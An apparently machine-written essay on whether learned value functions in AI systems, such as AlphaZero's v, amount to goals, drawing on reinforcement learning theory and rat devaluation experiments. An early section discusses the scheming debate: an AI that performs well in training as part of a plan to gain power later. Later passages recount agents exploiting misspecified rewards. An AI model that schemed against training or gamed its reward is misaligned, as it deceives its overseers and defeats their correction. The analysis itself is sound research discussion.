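# Learned value functions and internal evaluators as represented goals

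## What goal realism claims and what a learned evaluator is

The chess program Stockfish contains a small neural network that takes in a board position and estimates, as a single number, how well the side to move is doing. A separate search routine uses these numbers to find the best move, as *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, has a network that outputs a similar number along with a list of move probabilities. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), this number, written v, lies between −1 and 1 and estimates the expected result of the game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

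It is unclear whether such a number shows that the network has the goal of winning. A program that steers towards positions with high numbers will win a lot of games, and the number seems to be part of the reason. But a bookmaker's odds also track who is winning, and nobody thinks the odds have a goal.

An evaluator is any component or internal pattern that scores states, plans or options, such as Stockfish's network or AlphaZero's v. It is learned if training, rather than a programmer, determined how it scores. Many AI systems contain a learned evaluator or had one during training, so learned evaluators are a natural place to look for goals inside a machine. Whether finding one shows that the system has a goal depends on what counts as a goal.

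### Two views of what a goal is

Belrose and Pope (2024) named the two sides of this dispute in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They define goal realism as the view that goals are "explanatorily fundamental", meaning that the goal comes first and the behaviour follows from it. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of goals is "just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On the reductionist account, training gives a system many rules of thumb triggered by different situations, and people may find it useful to summarize the result as a goal. Belrose and Pope are reductionists. Belrose has elsewhere called goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting what a system will do.

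Long before anyone trained a large network, philosophers argued about whether having a goal requires an internal representation of it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) contrasts Jerry Fodor, who thought it does, with Daniel Dennett, who explained behaviour by attributing goals without saying how a system realises them internally.

The dispute matters to AI safety because it bears on a counting argument for expecting AIs to scheme. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument is that many different goals would give an AI a reason to play along in training, whereas an AI that behaves well without such a plan needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more ways for training to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks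 never generalise. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet trained networks do generalise. A defender of the counting argument could answer that counting fails for behaviours but works for goals, because goals are the deeper cause. Belrose and Pope attack goal realism because that answer depends on it.

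The debate over goal realism matters because it affects estimates of how likely scheming is. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% in a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods, while Belrose and Pope put the chance of it emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The dispute continued in May 2026, when the post *Counting arguments in AI safety* criticised counting arguments at length. Its author conceded in the discussion below the post that they carry some weight, but less the further they are from how training works. Goal realism alone is not enough for scheming. Carlsmith's schemer must also understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the training episode ends, and expect good performance to bring it or other AIs power.

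Goal realism comes in stronger and weaker forms, and the counting argument relies on a strong one. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever the slot contains, so that one could change the goal without changing the engine. In the section on "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness, Carlsmith doubts that real systems will be so tidy, and suspects that humans are somewhere between the clean picture and a tangle of habits and impulses. Belrose and Pope also argue that training a whole network for one task tends to work better than assembling it from reusable parts. Both points count against the goal slot, but much less against the modest claim that some internal states are goals and help to explain what a system does, whether or not anyone could replace them. Evidence about learned evaluators bears mostly on the modest claim.

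Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive, since one could reduce goals directly to brain states. Another problem is that goals could depend on possible behaviour in this way and still explain actual behaviour. Similarly, a room's temperature explains thermometer readings, even though it can't change without a change in what some thermometer would read.

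### Reinforcement learning in a six-square game

Most of these evaluators come from reinforcement learning, which Sutton and Barto define in the field's standard textbook as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal.

Six squares stand in a row, numbered 0 to 5. A token starts on square 1 and moves one square left or right at each step. Each step gives a reward, which is 0.5 for reaching square 0, 1 for reaching square 5, and 0 otherwise. The game ends when the token reaches square 0 or square 5, and one complete game is called an episode. The rule that picks the moves, such as "always go right", is called the policy. A policy can also assign probabilities to moves, such as going right nine times out of ten.

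The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, and it usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next step, r₁ the reward for the one after, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task could go on for ever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. In the six-square game it can also reverse the best choice. From square 1 the token needs four steps to reach the big prize, so going right returns γ³, while going left returns 0.5 at once. With γ at 0.9, right is better (0.729 against 0.5). With γ at 0.7, right is worth only 0.343, and the best policy takes the small prize.

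A value function gives the expected return from each state. The overview writes it V, and the answer depends on the policy that will make the remaining moves. With γ at 0.9, the values in the game are these:

| Square | V under "always right" | V under "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.365 |

A related function, Q, scores an action in a state. If the player goes right on every later step, Q is 0.729 for stepping right from square 1 and 0.5 for stepping left.

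Anyone can work out the values by hand in a game this small, but in a large one a network has to learn to estimate them. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which an actor (the policy) selects actions and a critic (a learned value function) evaluates them. Suppose that early in training the critic scores square 3 at 0.5 and square 4 at 0.8, and the actor steps from 3 to 4. The step earns no reward, but the new square is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after discounting, which is 0.22 more than the critic's estimate for square 3. Researchers call this difference the temporal-difference error. Because it is positive, the training algorithm makes the actor more likely to step right from square 3 and raises the critic's score for that square.

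AlphaZero's v fits the same scheme. In chess, as *Diversifying AI* (2023) explains, the reward is the outcome of the game, and training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between v and that outcome. All the reward arrives at the end, so the undiscounted return from any position is the final result, and v is a value function in the textbook sense.

### Reading and altering a network's activations

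Stockfish's developers and DeepMind built networks that output their evaluations, so anyone can read them. Other networks may compute an evaluation in their middle layers, where it isn't labeled. Finding it requires examining the network's activations, which are the numbers its units compute as it turns a particular input into an output. Activations change with each input, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

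A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations. To look for a hidden chess evaluation, one could record a middle layer's activations on many thousands of positions, note who won each game, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the winner. If the sum also predicts well on new positions, the layer carries information about who is winning. But the board itself carries the same information, and a powerful enough probe could work out who is winning without the network having done so. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with winning, such as having more pieces. Even a perfectly accurate probe would not show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

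To find that out, researchers have to change the model's activations. In steering, they add a direction to the activations, such as the one the probe associates with winning, and check whether the output changes. In ablation, they remove part of the activations and see what the model can no longer do. Patching, a closely related method, replaces activations with ones saved from a different run.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used several of these methods on a language model that writes code. They gave the model prompts listing two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes, and looked for an internal record of the task it was about to code. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current one. To read the record, they fed it into a separate run of the same model that had no other information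 about the task, and had that run describe the operation. When the record came from three tokens (word fragments) before the code began, more than 90% of the descriptions at least partly matched what the model then wrote, as judged by another language model. The record could also direct what the model wrote. When they moved it from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually wrote the same operation in C++.

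The ablation results are harder to interpret. When the researchers cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model went on coding the next task about as well as before. When they cut off 250 heads, performance fell sharply. Yet the model still managed when the 122 heads were nearly the only ones in the upper layers that could attend to the description. Most likely, several parts of the network carry the same information and can stand in for one another. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that the missing part did nothing. A drop in performance can mislead too, because removing enough of any network will break something. Steering can mislead because a strong push can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. A change in the output then shows what the activations can do, which may differ from what they ordinarily do.

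Sen Sharma and colleagues found a record of which task comes next. This record isn't a score, so it isn't an evaluator, but the same methods and cautions apply to the search for an evaluator.

### Four questions about an evaluator

"Does it have a goal?" is too blunt a question to put to a network. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, treats a precise and measurable definition of a goal as something still to be found. It helps to ask four narrower things:

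1. Does the system encode an evaluation at all?
2. Does that evaluation affect what the system does?
3. What standard does it apply?
4. Over what span of time does it apply it?

Encoding is easy to establish for the two chess programs, since each outputs its evaluation as a number. Stockfish's network only scores positions, and the score affects play only because the search routine uses it. So if anything here has the goal of winning, the whole program is the better candidate. A further dispute is whether an evaluator needs this kind of search around it to count as a goal. This is closely related to the idea of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally.

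The standard of evaluation is what the scores depend on, and two scores that look alike can depend on different things. Training fitted AlphaZero's v to the results of games. Stockfish's developers trained their first such network on the evaluations of millions of positions, each computed with a search of moderate depth. Its standard is therefore roughly the evaluation that a somewhat deeper search would give, which is only indirectly tied to winning. The two standards usually agree, but they differ where a moderately deep search misjudges a position, so distinguishing them requires testing those positions.

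Some philosophers doubt that such tests can ever identify a single goal. Fodor, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, since in a pond the two are nearly always the same. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly question how anyone could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by some margin or within some time. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. That seems too strong for evaluators that researchers can read directly. Researchers can run AlphaZero's network on a narrow win and a crushing one and compare the two values of v, which rules out some candidate standards even if it never leaves exactly one.

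The span of time a learned evaluator covers depends partly on how the designers set up the training. In the six-square game, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to make the distant prize not worth walking to. AlphaZero's v covers one game, because it estimates the result of the current game. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would need goals about what happens after the episode ends, but v was never trained to predict anything after the last move.

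## What a value function contains besides a goal

In the six-square game, square 4 is worth 1 to a player who always goes right and 0.365 to a player who always goes left. The prizes and the board are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the player will move. The square's value to a player who always goes right would also drop to 0.365 if the big prize were worth 0.365 instead of 1, or if a trapdoor in front of square 5 ended the game with no prize 63.5% of the time. Someone who sees only the score of 0.365 can't tell whether it comes from the player's moves, the prize or the trapdoor.

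A value score combines what earns reward, how the world responds to each action, and what the agent will do later. Only the first looks much like a goal. The second is closer to a belief about the world, and the third is a prediction about the agent itself. A researcher who finds a value function inside a network has to separate the first from the other two before naming the system's goal.

### The Bellman equation and its inversion

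The Bellman equation shows where each ingredient enters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state it as a pair of equations. Slightly simplified, they are:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = E[Q(s,a)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is the next state, and E is an average. The first line accounts for the world by averaging over the states that the action might lead to, and the second accounts for the agent's own behavior by averaging over the actions that the policy might choose. Only the term r represents what earns reward.

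Moving one term across gives the inversion:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

The reward for an action equals its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the six-square game with γ = 0.9, stepping right from square 3 has a Q-value of 0.9 and leads to a square worth 1, so the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Stepping right from square 4 has a Q-value of 1 and ends the game, so there is no later value to subtract and the implied reward is 1, which is the prize.

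*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) and *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both prove that each Q function matches exactly one reward function of this kind, given the policy, the environment's dynamics and the discount. Engineers use this result to recover rewards from Q functions. For example, the method in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first learns scores from an expert's behaviour, then trains a second network to output the rewards those scores imply.

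*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) shows that someone who already knows the reward can use the same equation to work out where each action leads. Stepping right from square 2 has a Q of 0.81 and earns nothing, so the next square must be worth 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. Only square 3 has that value, so the step leads to square 3. In a small test environment with accurate values, Adamczyk's method correctly predicted the result of every action in every state. It has trouble distinguishing states with the same value, such as squares 0 and 5, which both end the game and have a value of 0. Still, the result shows that the table of values mixes information about how the board is laid out with information about where the rewards are.

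The inversion also always produces an answer, which limits what it can prove. According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine the behaviour of language models, any continuous function that scores actions is the optimal Q function for some reward. Finding a reward that fits a system's scores therefore means little, because even arbitrary scores would fit one, unless the reward is also simple and predicts what the system does in new situations.

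### One set of scores, two goals

Three rooms in a row, A, B and C, lead to an exit worth 10. An agent always walks forward, and its value function scores the rooms 8.1, 9 and 10. What the scores imply about its goal depends on the discount that one assumes:

| Room | Score | Implied reward with γ = 0.9 | Implied reward with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 | 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 |
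| B | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Two different goals fit these scores perfectly, and both send the agent to the exit. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, only the exit earns reward, and the earlier rooms score lower because they are further from it. If γ is 1, delay doesn't lower the scores, and the earlier rooms score lower because the agent receives a negative reward for leaving them.

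The two goals can still lead an agent to act differently if the prizes change and it recalculates its scores. Suppose the exit becomes worth 20, and someone in room A offers the agent 17 to stop there. If the agent cares only about the exit and discounts at 0.9, room A is now worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, so it should take the offer. If it doesn't discount but subtracts the step costs, room A is worth 20 − 1.9 = 18.1, so it should walk on.

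This ambiguity is easy to resolve for a critic that engineers trained on purpose, because the training code sets the discount, which also limits how far ahead a reward can matter. But if a network developed its own evaluator in its middle layers, there is no record of the discount. A discount of 0.9 is then the simpler explanation, because the alternative needs two unexplained penalties that happen to have a ratio of 0.9. The simpler explanation seems likely to be right, though the scores alone don't prove it.

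### Reward shaping and what one can recover

Reward functions can differ far more than these two and still lead to the same best behaviour. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, so engineers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances, collecting reward on each approach without arriving.

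Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe form of shaping in 1999. As Skalse and colleagues restate it, the designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for states that end the task. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is the old reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step of any route adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and its last term cancels the first term of the step before. This cancelling continues along the route until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every route from the same starting point therefore gets the same adjustment, so the best route stays the best and the agent gains nothing extra by circling. For any shaping reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

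Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it does change the value function, because it lowers each state's score by that state's potential. Suppose a designer shapes the corridor with γ at 0.9 and sets the potentials to the old scores of 8.1, 9 and 10. Walking forward now earns 0 in every room, including the last, where the potential cancels the reward of 10 for exiting. Waiting a turn in room A used to earn 0 and now earns −0.81. An agent trained on these rewards would still head for the exit, but no action would ever earn it a positive reward. Its value function would score every room 0, so only its Q function would show that walking is better than waiting.

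Anyone trying to infer a system's goals therefore needs to know how much each kind of evidence can reveal about them. The table assumes that the observer knows the environment's dynamics and the discount factor. The first row follows from the Bellman equation, and Skalse and colleagues proved the other three.

| Evidence | What it settles about the reward | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| V and the policy | The average reward for what the agent does in each state | Rewards for actions the agent never takes |
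| Q | The average reward for each action | How that reward divides among the action's possible outcomes |
| A policy that makes random errors, with costlier errors rarer | The same as Q, apart from shaping | The potential Φ, and the division among outcomes |
| An optimal policy | Which actions are best | How much better they are, and most other things |

AlphaZero's v belongs in the first row. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V determines the reward for walking forward but not for waiting in room A. If the agent's policy is optimal, the reward for waiting is at most 0.81, but it could be 0.8 or minus a million.

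Two reward functions that give the same Q-values can also differ greatly. Suppose an action leads to a warm room or a cold room with equal probability, no other action leads to either room, and the episode ends there. The action has a Q-value of 5 if the warm room gives a reward of 10 and the cold room 0, or if those rewards are swapped. If the probability of reaching the warm room rises to 90%, the action is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a new environment responds differently to actions, a reward function that fits the old Q-values perfectly can imply almost anything about the value of actions in the new one.

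An observer who sees only behaviour is even worse off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions can fit the same behaviour under one discount yet be as far apart as their distance measure allows under another, even if the two discounts are almost equal. A shaping term that cancels exactly at a discount of 0.9 leaves a remainder at 0.91, and because the potentials can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can be much larger than the original reward.

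Economists have the same problem when they infer what workers want from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard economic model of such choices is equivalent to one that machine learning researchers use, so no amount of data on choices can distinguish them. In the economic model, people's choices vary because of private, momentary shifts in what each option is worth to them, whereas in the machine learning model, the agent gets a bonus for varying its behaviour.

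This gives goal realists a reason to look inside a system. Someone who can read its Q function, and knows what the Q function is, learns more about the reward than they could by watching its behaviour for any length of time. Treating every policy as an implicit evaluator that scores its favoured actions highest would seem to make thermostats evaluators too.

### Means and ends

A value function gives high scores to things that are good in themselves and to things that merely lead to them. The philosopher Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses the example of ordering an ice cream. Ordering has a high Q because it leads to eating the ice cream, but it earns little reward itself. Reward corresponds loosely to what philosophers call intrinsic value, while Q also includes instrumental value.

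AlphaZero will usually give a high value v to a chess position with an extra queen, which by convention is worth about nine pawns. We can test whether it values the queen itself or only winning by calculating the reward implied by a capture, which is the Q of the capture minus the discounted value of the resulting position. Suppose the opponent leaves a queen undefended and v jumps from 0 to 0.8. Capturing the queen then has a Q of 0.8 and leads to a position worth 0.8, so with no discount the implied reward for the capture is 0. In this example, the queen is valued only because it makes a win more likely, and v had already risen to reflect that when the opponent made the mistake.

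A chess program rewarded only for capturing queens, at nine points each, would score the position at about 9 just before a capture and about 0 just after it, because the value function V counts only rewards still to come. So a score that falls by the queen's value after the capture shows that capturing the queen was an end, while a score that stays high shows that it was a means.

Sacrifices are another test. If giving up the queen forces checkmate, a program that values queens only as a means to winning should score the resulting position close to 1. But a real network only approximates the return, and material predicts winning so well that v may stay too high in the occasional position where an extra queen is useless. A few such errors wouldn't show whether the network had misjudged how much a queen helps it win or had learned to value queens slightly for their own sake.

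Confusing means with ends can lead to very bad results, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. The agent starts in a waiting area, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say one in a hundred. Leaving takes it to a stepping stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay put or move on to a goal worth, say, 20, after which it returns to the waiting area. The best policy is to repeat this cycle, which earns about 0.19 per step on average. If the reward function mistakenly gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1, the cycle appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 1. The agent therefore stays there for good and actually loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

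Marklund and colleagues found a real case of value being mistaken for reward in a 2018 study of Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. The study's reward function, trained from human feedback, gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, where success is near, so the agent climbed there and stayed. They argue that a common way of learning rewards can lead to this mistake. People who compare two short clips of behaviour naturally prefer the one that ends in a promising position. If the learning method treats these preferences as judgments of only what happened during the clips, it can learn V and use it as the reward.

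Anyone who infers a system's goal from its highest-scoring states can make the same mistake. Room C has the highest score in the corridor, but the agent doesn't linger there. An agent that treated the scores themselves as its reward would stay in room C permanently.

### Is a forecast a desire?

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still argue that a value function is a forecast and not any part of a goal. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by saying that a false belief should change to match the world, whereas an unsatisfied desire is a reason to change the world. By this test V is a belief, because training adjusts it to match the returns that actually arrive. V can also be accurate for a policy that nobody would recommend. In the six-square game, the values for "always left" are perfectly accurate forecasts of the returns from a poor strategy.

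One reply is that a forecast of return becomes motivational when it is used to select actions. Suppose a program uses AlphaZero's network and plays to win by picking whichever move leads to the highest v for its own side. If a programmer changes the rule so that it picks the lowest v, it will play to lose. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so they can't be the goal by themselves. But the forecasts and the rule together do what a desire to win or lose would do, so neither program needs a further desire stored somewhere else.

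Affecting behaviour doesn't seem to be enough to make something a desire, because beliefs affect behaviour too. A driver who believes that a bridge is closed will turn round, but only because of some separate aim, such as getting home. With a different aim, the same belief might lead to a different action. Besides its value function, the chess program has only a rule to pick the move with the highest score, and a program that collected queens would use the same rule. One program pursues wins and the other pursues queens because their scores forecast different quantities. So although the rule is needed to turn scores into moves, most of the goal's content comes from the value function.

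V is perhaps most like a person's judgement that a job is worth taking, which combines what they want with what they expect. Aronowitz argues that human minds don't cleanly separate the two, although many models of rational choice do. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household, became an atheist and rejected the rule against mixing meat and dairy. Masha still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy, so an old value still shapes how she divides up her options. Something similar could be true of a learned evaluator. Its scores depend on which differences between situations the network represents, because two positions that it represents identically must get the same score.

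The reply creates two problems for goal realists. If a forecast becomes a motive when it is used to select actions, then identical scores can be part of a goal in one program but not in another. Errors also become hard to classify. Suppose v overrates a certain kind of blocked position that is really a draw, and the program keeps steering into it. During training this looks like a false belief, which further games would tend to correct. After training stops, nothing corrects it, and the program keeps seeking out blocked positions just as it would if it liked them.

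## Whether a stored score is a goal or a habit

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it wants the food, or just because pressing was rewarded in the past. Its behaviour looks the same either way while the food stays appealing. Psychologists separate the two cases by making the food unappealing and checking whether the rat still presses. We can test a learned evaluator in the same way, by checking whether its scores change when the outcome they are based on stops being worth having.

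### Outcome devaluation in rats

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever but received no food, the group with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group.

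Withholding the food matters because a rat that received it could learn during the test that pressing now brings something nasty. The control group rules out the possibility that any food aversion makes rats press less, and later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. So the rats that pressed less had combined two facts learned at different times: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

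Long training can abolish the effect. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews later experiments in which heavily trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call such pressing habitual, and reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that changes when the outcome's value does. *Stimulus control of habits*, a rat experiment from 2023, reports this habitual pattern. Rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats while no pellets came, but less than the controls once the pellets returned. They evidently disliked the pellets, but this did not reduce their pressing until the pellets returned.

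Training doesn't always have this result. Rats that learn two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In people, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits through very long training and failed each time, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

### Cached and computed scores

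Daw, Niv and Dayan explain the rats' behaviour with two ways of scoring an action. A cached score is a single stored number that summarises how much reward the action has led to. The animal works out a computed score when it needs one, from what the action leads to and how good that outcome is now.

Suppose a left lever delivers a pellet worth 1 and a right lever delivers syrup worth 0.8. A caching agent stores 1 for the left lever and 0.8 for the right. A computing agent stores which food each lever delivers and, separately, what each food is worth. Someone then spoils the pellets, and both agents find out by eating some away from the levers.

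| | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached scores, before | 1 | 0.8 | Left |
| Cached scores, after the pellets spoil | 1 | 0.8 | Left |
| Cached scores, after one spoiled pellet from the left lever | 0.5 | 0.8 | Right |
| Computed scores, before | 1 | 0.8 | Left |
| Computed scores, after the pellets spoil | 0 | 0.8 | Right |

The caching agent may well have learned that pellets are now worthless, but the lever's score is stored separately and changes only when the agent presses the lever. In the third row, each press moves the stored score halfway towards the reward received, so it falls from 1 to 0.5. If each press moved it only a tenth of the way, the score would fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, and the agent would need three spoiled pellets before it switched.

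In a real test no food arrives, so the cached score for pressing falls in every rat, including those that still like the food. Experimenters therefore compare these rats with rats that no longer like it, instead of just watching whether a rat slows down. If pressing depended only on cached scores, both groups would slow down equally.

Using a cached score takes little time or memory. Computing a score means following a branching set of possible futures, which takes more of both and gets less accurate with each step. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever score is less uncertain. Early in training this is the computed score, because a single new experience immediately affects the score of every action that leads to it. With practice the cached scores become reliable too, and for an action several steps from the food they become more reliable than a long computation.

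This also explains the rats with two actions and two foods, which have less experience of each and so stay longer in the early stage. In the researchers' simulations, long training produced habits with one lever but not with two actions. Studies of brain damage suggest that the two methods are physically separate. Damage to one part of the striatum keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The failed attempts with people are harder to explain this way. Perhaps a simple task takes a person so little thought that caching never becomes worthwhile.

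### The successor representation

There is also an intermediate method, which Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) analyse in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. The successor representation stores, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. Values then come from a single sum:

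V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

Here M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum runs over all states s′. Like the computing agent, this agent stores rewards separately from its predictions of where its behaviour leads. But M already totals the expected future visits to each state, so the agent doesn't have to search ahead. With the two levers, the agent would switch as soon as it learned that pellets were worthless.

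It does less well in the six-square game. Suppose the token has always gone right and γ is 0.9. The stored weights on the big prize then equal the squares' values under "always right", from 0.729 on square 1 to 1 on square 4. If the prize drops from 1 to 0.2, all four values drop to a fifth as soon as the agent learns of the change. On square 1, going right is now worth about 0.15 and stepping left is worth 0.5, so an agent that compares the two correctly steps left.

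On square 3, though, it still goes right for a return of 0.18, even though walking left to the small prize would return 0.405. The agent misses this because M records where it used to go, and it never went left. More varied experience helps. In a maze simulation by Russek and colleagues, an agent that had first wandered at random immediately found the shortest path to a newly placed reward.

Changes in the route are harder for the agent to handle. Suppose the prize is worth 1 again, but a wall now separates squares 3 and 4. The agent discovers the wall by starting on square 3 and bumping into it, which corrects the expected visits from square 3 only. The entries for squares 1 and 2 don't change, so from square 1 the agent sets off towards a prize it can no longer reach. An agent that computes its scores from one-step links would turn left at once. Since some early experiments found that animals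 take the detour, Russek and colleagues doubt that the successor representation alone could explain animal planning.

Devaluation therefore can't distinguish an agent that searches from one with a good successor representation. An experiment in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* changes the rewards and the sequences leading to them separately. People learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and choose between the two starting points. Someone relying on a successor representation can adjust to the swapped rewards without further experience, but can adjust to the swapped stimuli only after going through the sequences from the start again.

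Either way, passing the devaluation test requires a representation of the outcome that is separate from the overall score.

### What a bare critic lacks

A critic that outputs one number per state looks like a store of cached scores. A score of 0.9 could mean that a pellet is coming, or syrup, or an even chance of something better. The critic may well recognise pellets in its input, but it has no separate pellet value that could drop to 0 and lower the score of every state leading to pellets. AlphaZero's v has the same limitation, so it would still score positions by the old rule if the rule for winning changed. An observer who knows the environment can use the Bellman equation to calculate the rewards from a set of Q-values, but the critic doesn't do this calculation.

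A sceptic about goals can therefore argue that a critic represents how good a state is without representing what is wanted. In the psychologists' terms, a system that acts on such a critic has habits, which are supposed to contrast with goal-directed action.

A goal realist can reply that a habit's score can also be right or wrong. Training fitted the left lever's score to the reward that pressing brought, so the score is wrong if it doesn't match that reward, and further presses would correct it. Daw and colleagues themselves describe both controllers as pursuing "identical rational ends", with caching sometimes the better way to achieve them. They reject the idea that habits are irrational impulses interfering with a rational planner.

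I would grant the realist that a cached score is an internal state that helps to explain behaviour, which is enough for the modest form of goal realism.

 

But the habitual rat has something closer to a preference for pressing. It doesn't want the pellet, since it goes on pressing even when pellets disgust it. Similarly, a network that relies only on a cached critic favours certain states, so anyone who expects it to pursue whatever made those states rewarding will be wrong when the states no longer provide it.

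### From rats to networks

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version of the devaluation test for reinforcement learning programs, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it. An agent learns to reach two places, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The reward at the first place then drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside a zone around that place, which it cannot leave. It can therefore observe the lower reward but can't practise new routes. The researchers then freeze the agent's weights and start it from points all over the environment. If it makes full use of the new reward, it will head for the second place from almost everywhere outside the zone.

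Several systems that learn a model of their environment do badly on this test. MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches using a learned model, did much better than a method without a model but fell well short of ideal. PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn their models from images, both failed to adapt when controlling a simulated arm with two targets.

Not all of these failures show that the systems have habits. DreamerV2 trains on a store of past experience. When Wan and colleagues left the old records in place, its model kept overestimating the reward that had dropped. When they cleared the store, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. A rat that never learned that the pellets had gone bad would keep pressing too, which is why psychologists check the aversion separately. The problem is at least partly fixable. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues deleted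 only the old records that resembled the new ones, and both systems adapted substantially better (*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, 2023).

A smaller experiment by Wan and colleagues comes closer to the rats' habits. Two programs learned the same kind of one-step model of a grid and did equally well before the reward changed. One used its model to refresh the stored values of squares chosen at random, while the other refreshed only the square it was on. Only the first program switched to the better goal. The second also looked one step ahead before each move, but it scored the squares ahead with outdated stored values. A system can therefore search and still depend on stored values, and Wan and colleagues suspect that something similar partly explains MuZero's result.

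Unlike a rat, a network with frozen weights can't learn that an outcome has gone bad, so the information has to come through its input. This can work if training has prepared the network to use that information. In *Adaptive World Models* (2024), a standard Dreamer agent struggled when the target speed for a simulated runner changed, while agents that received information about the current task adapted. For a language model, the input could be an instruction, which can also shift its internal preference signals.

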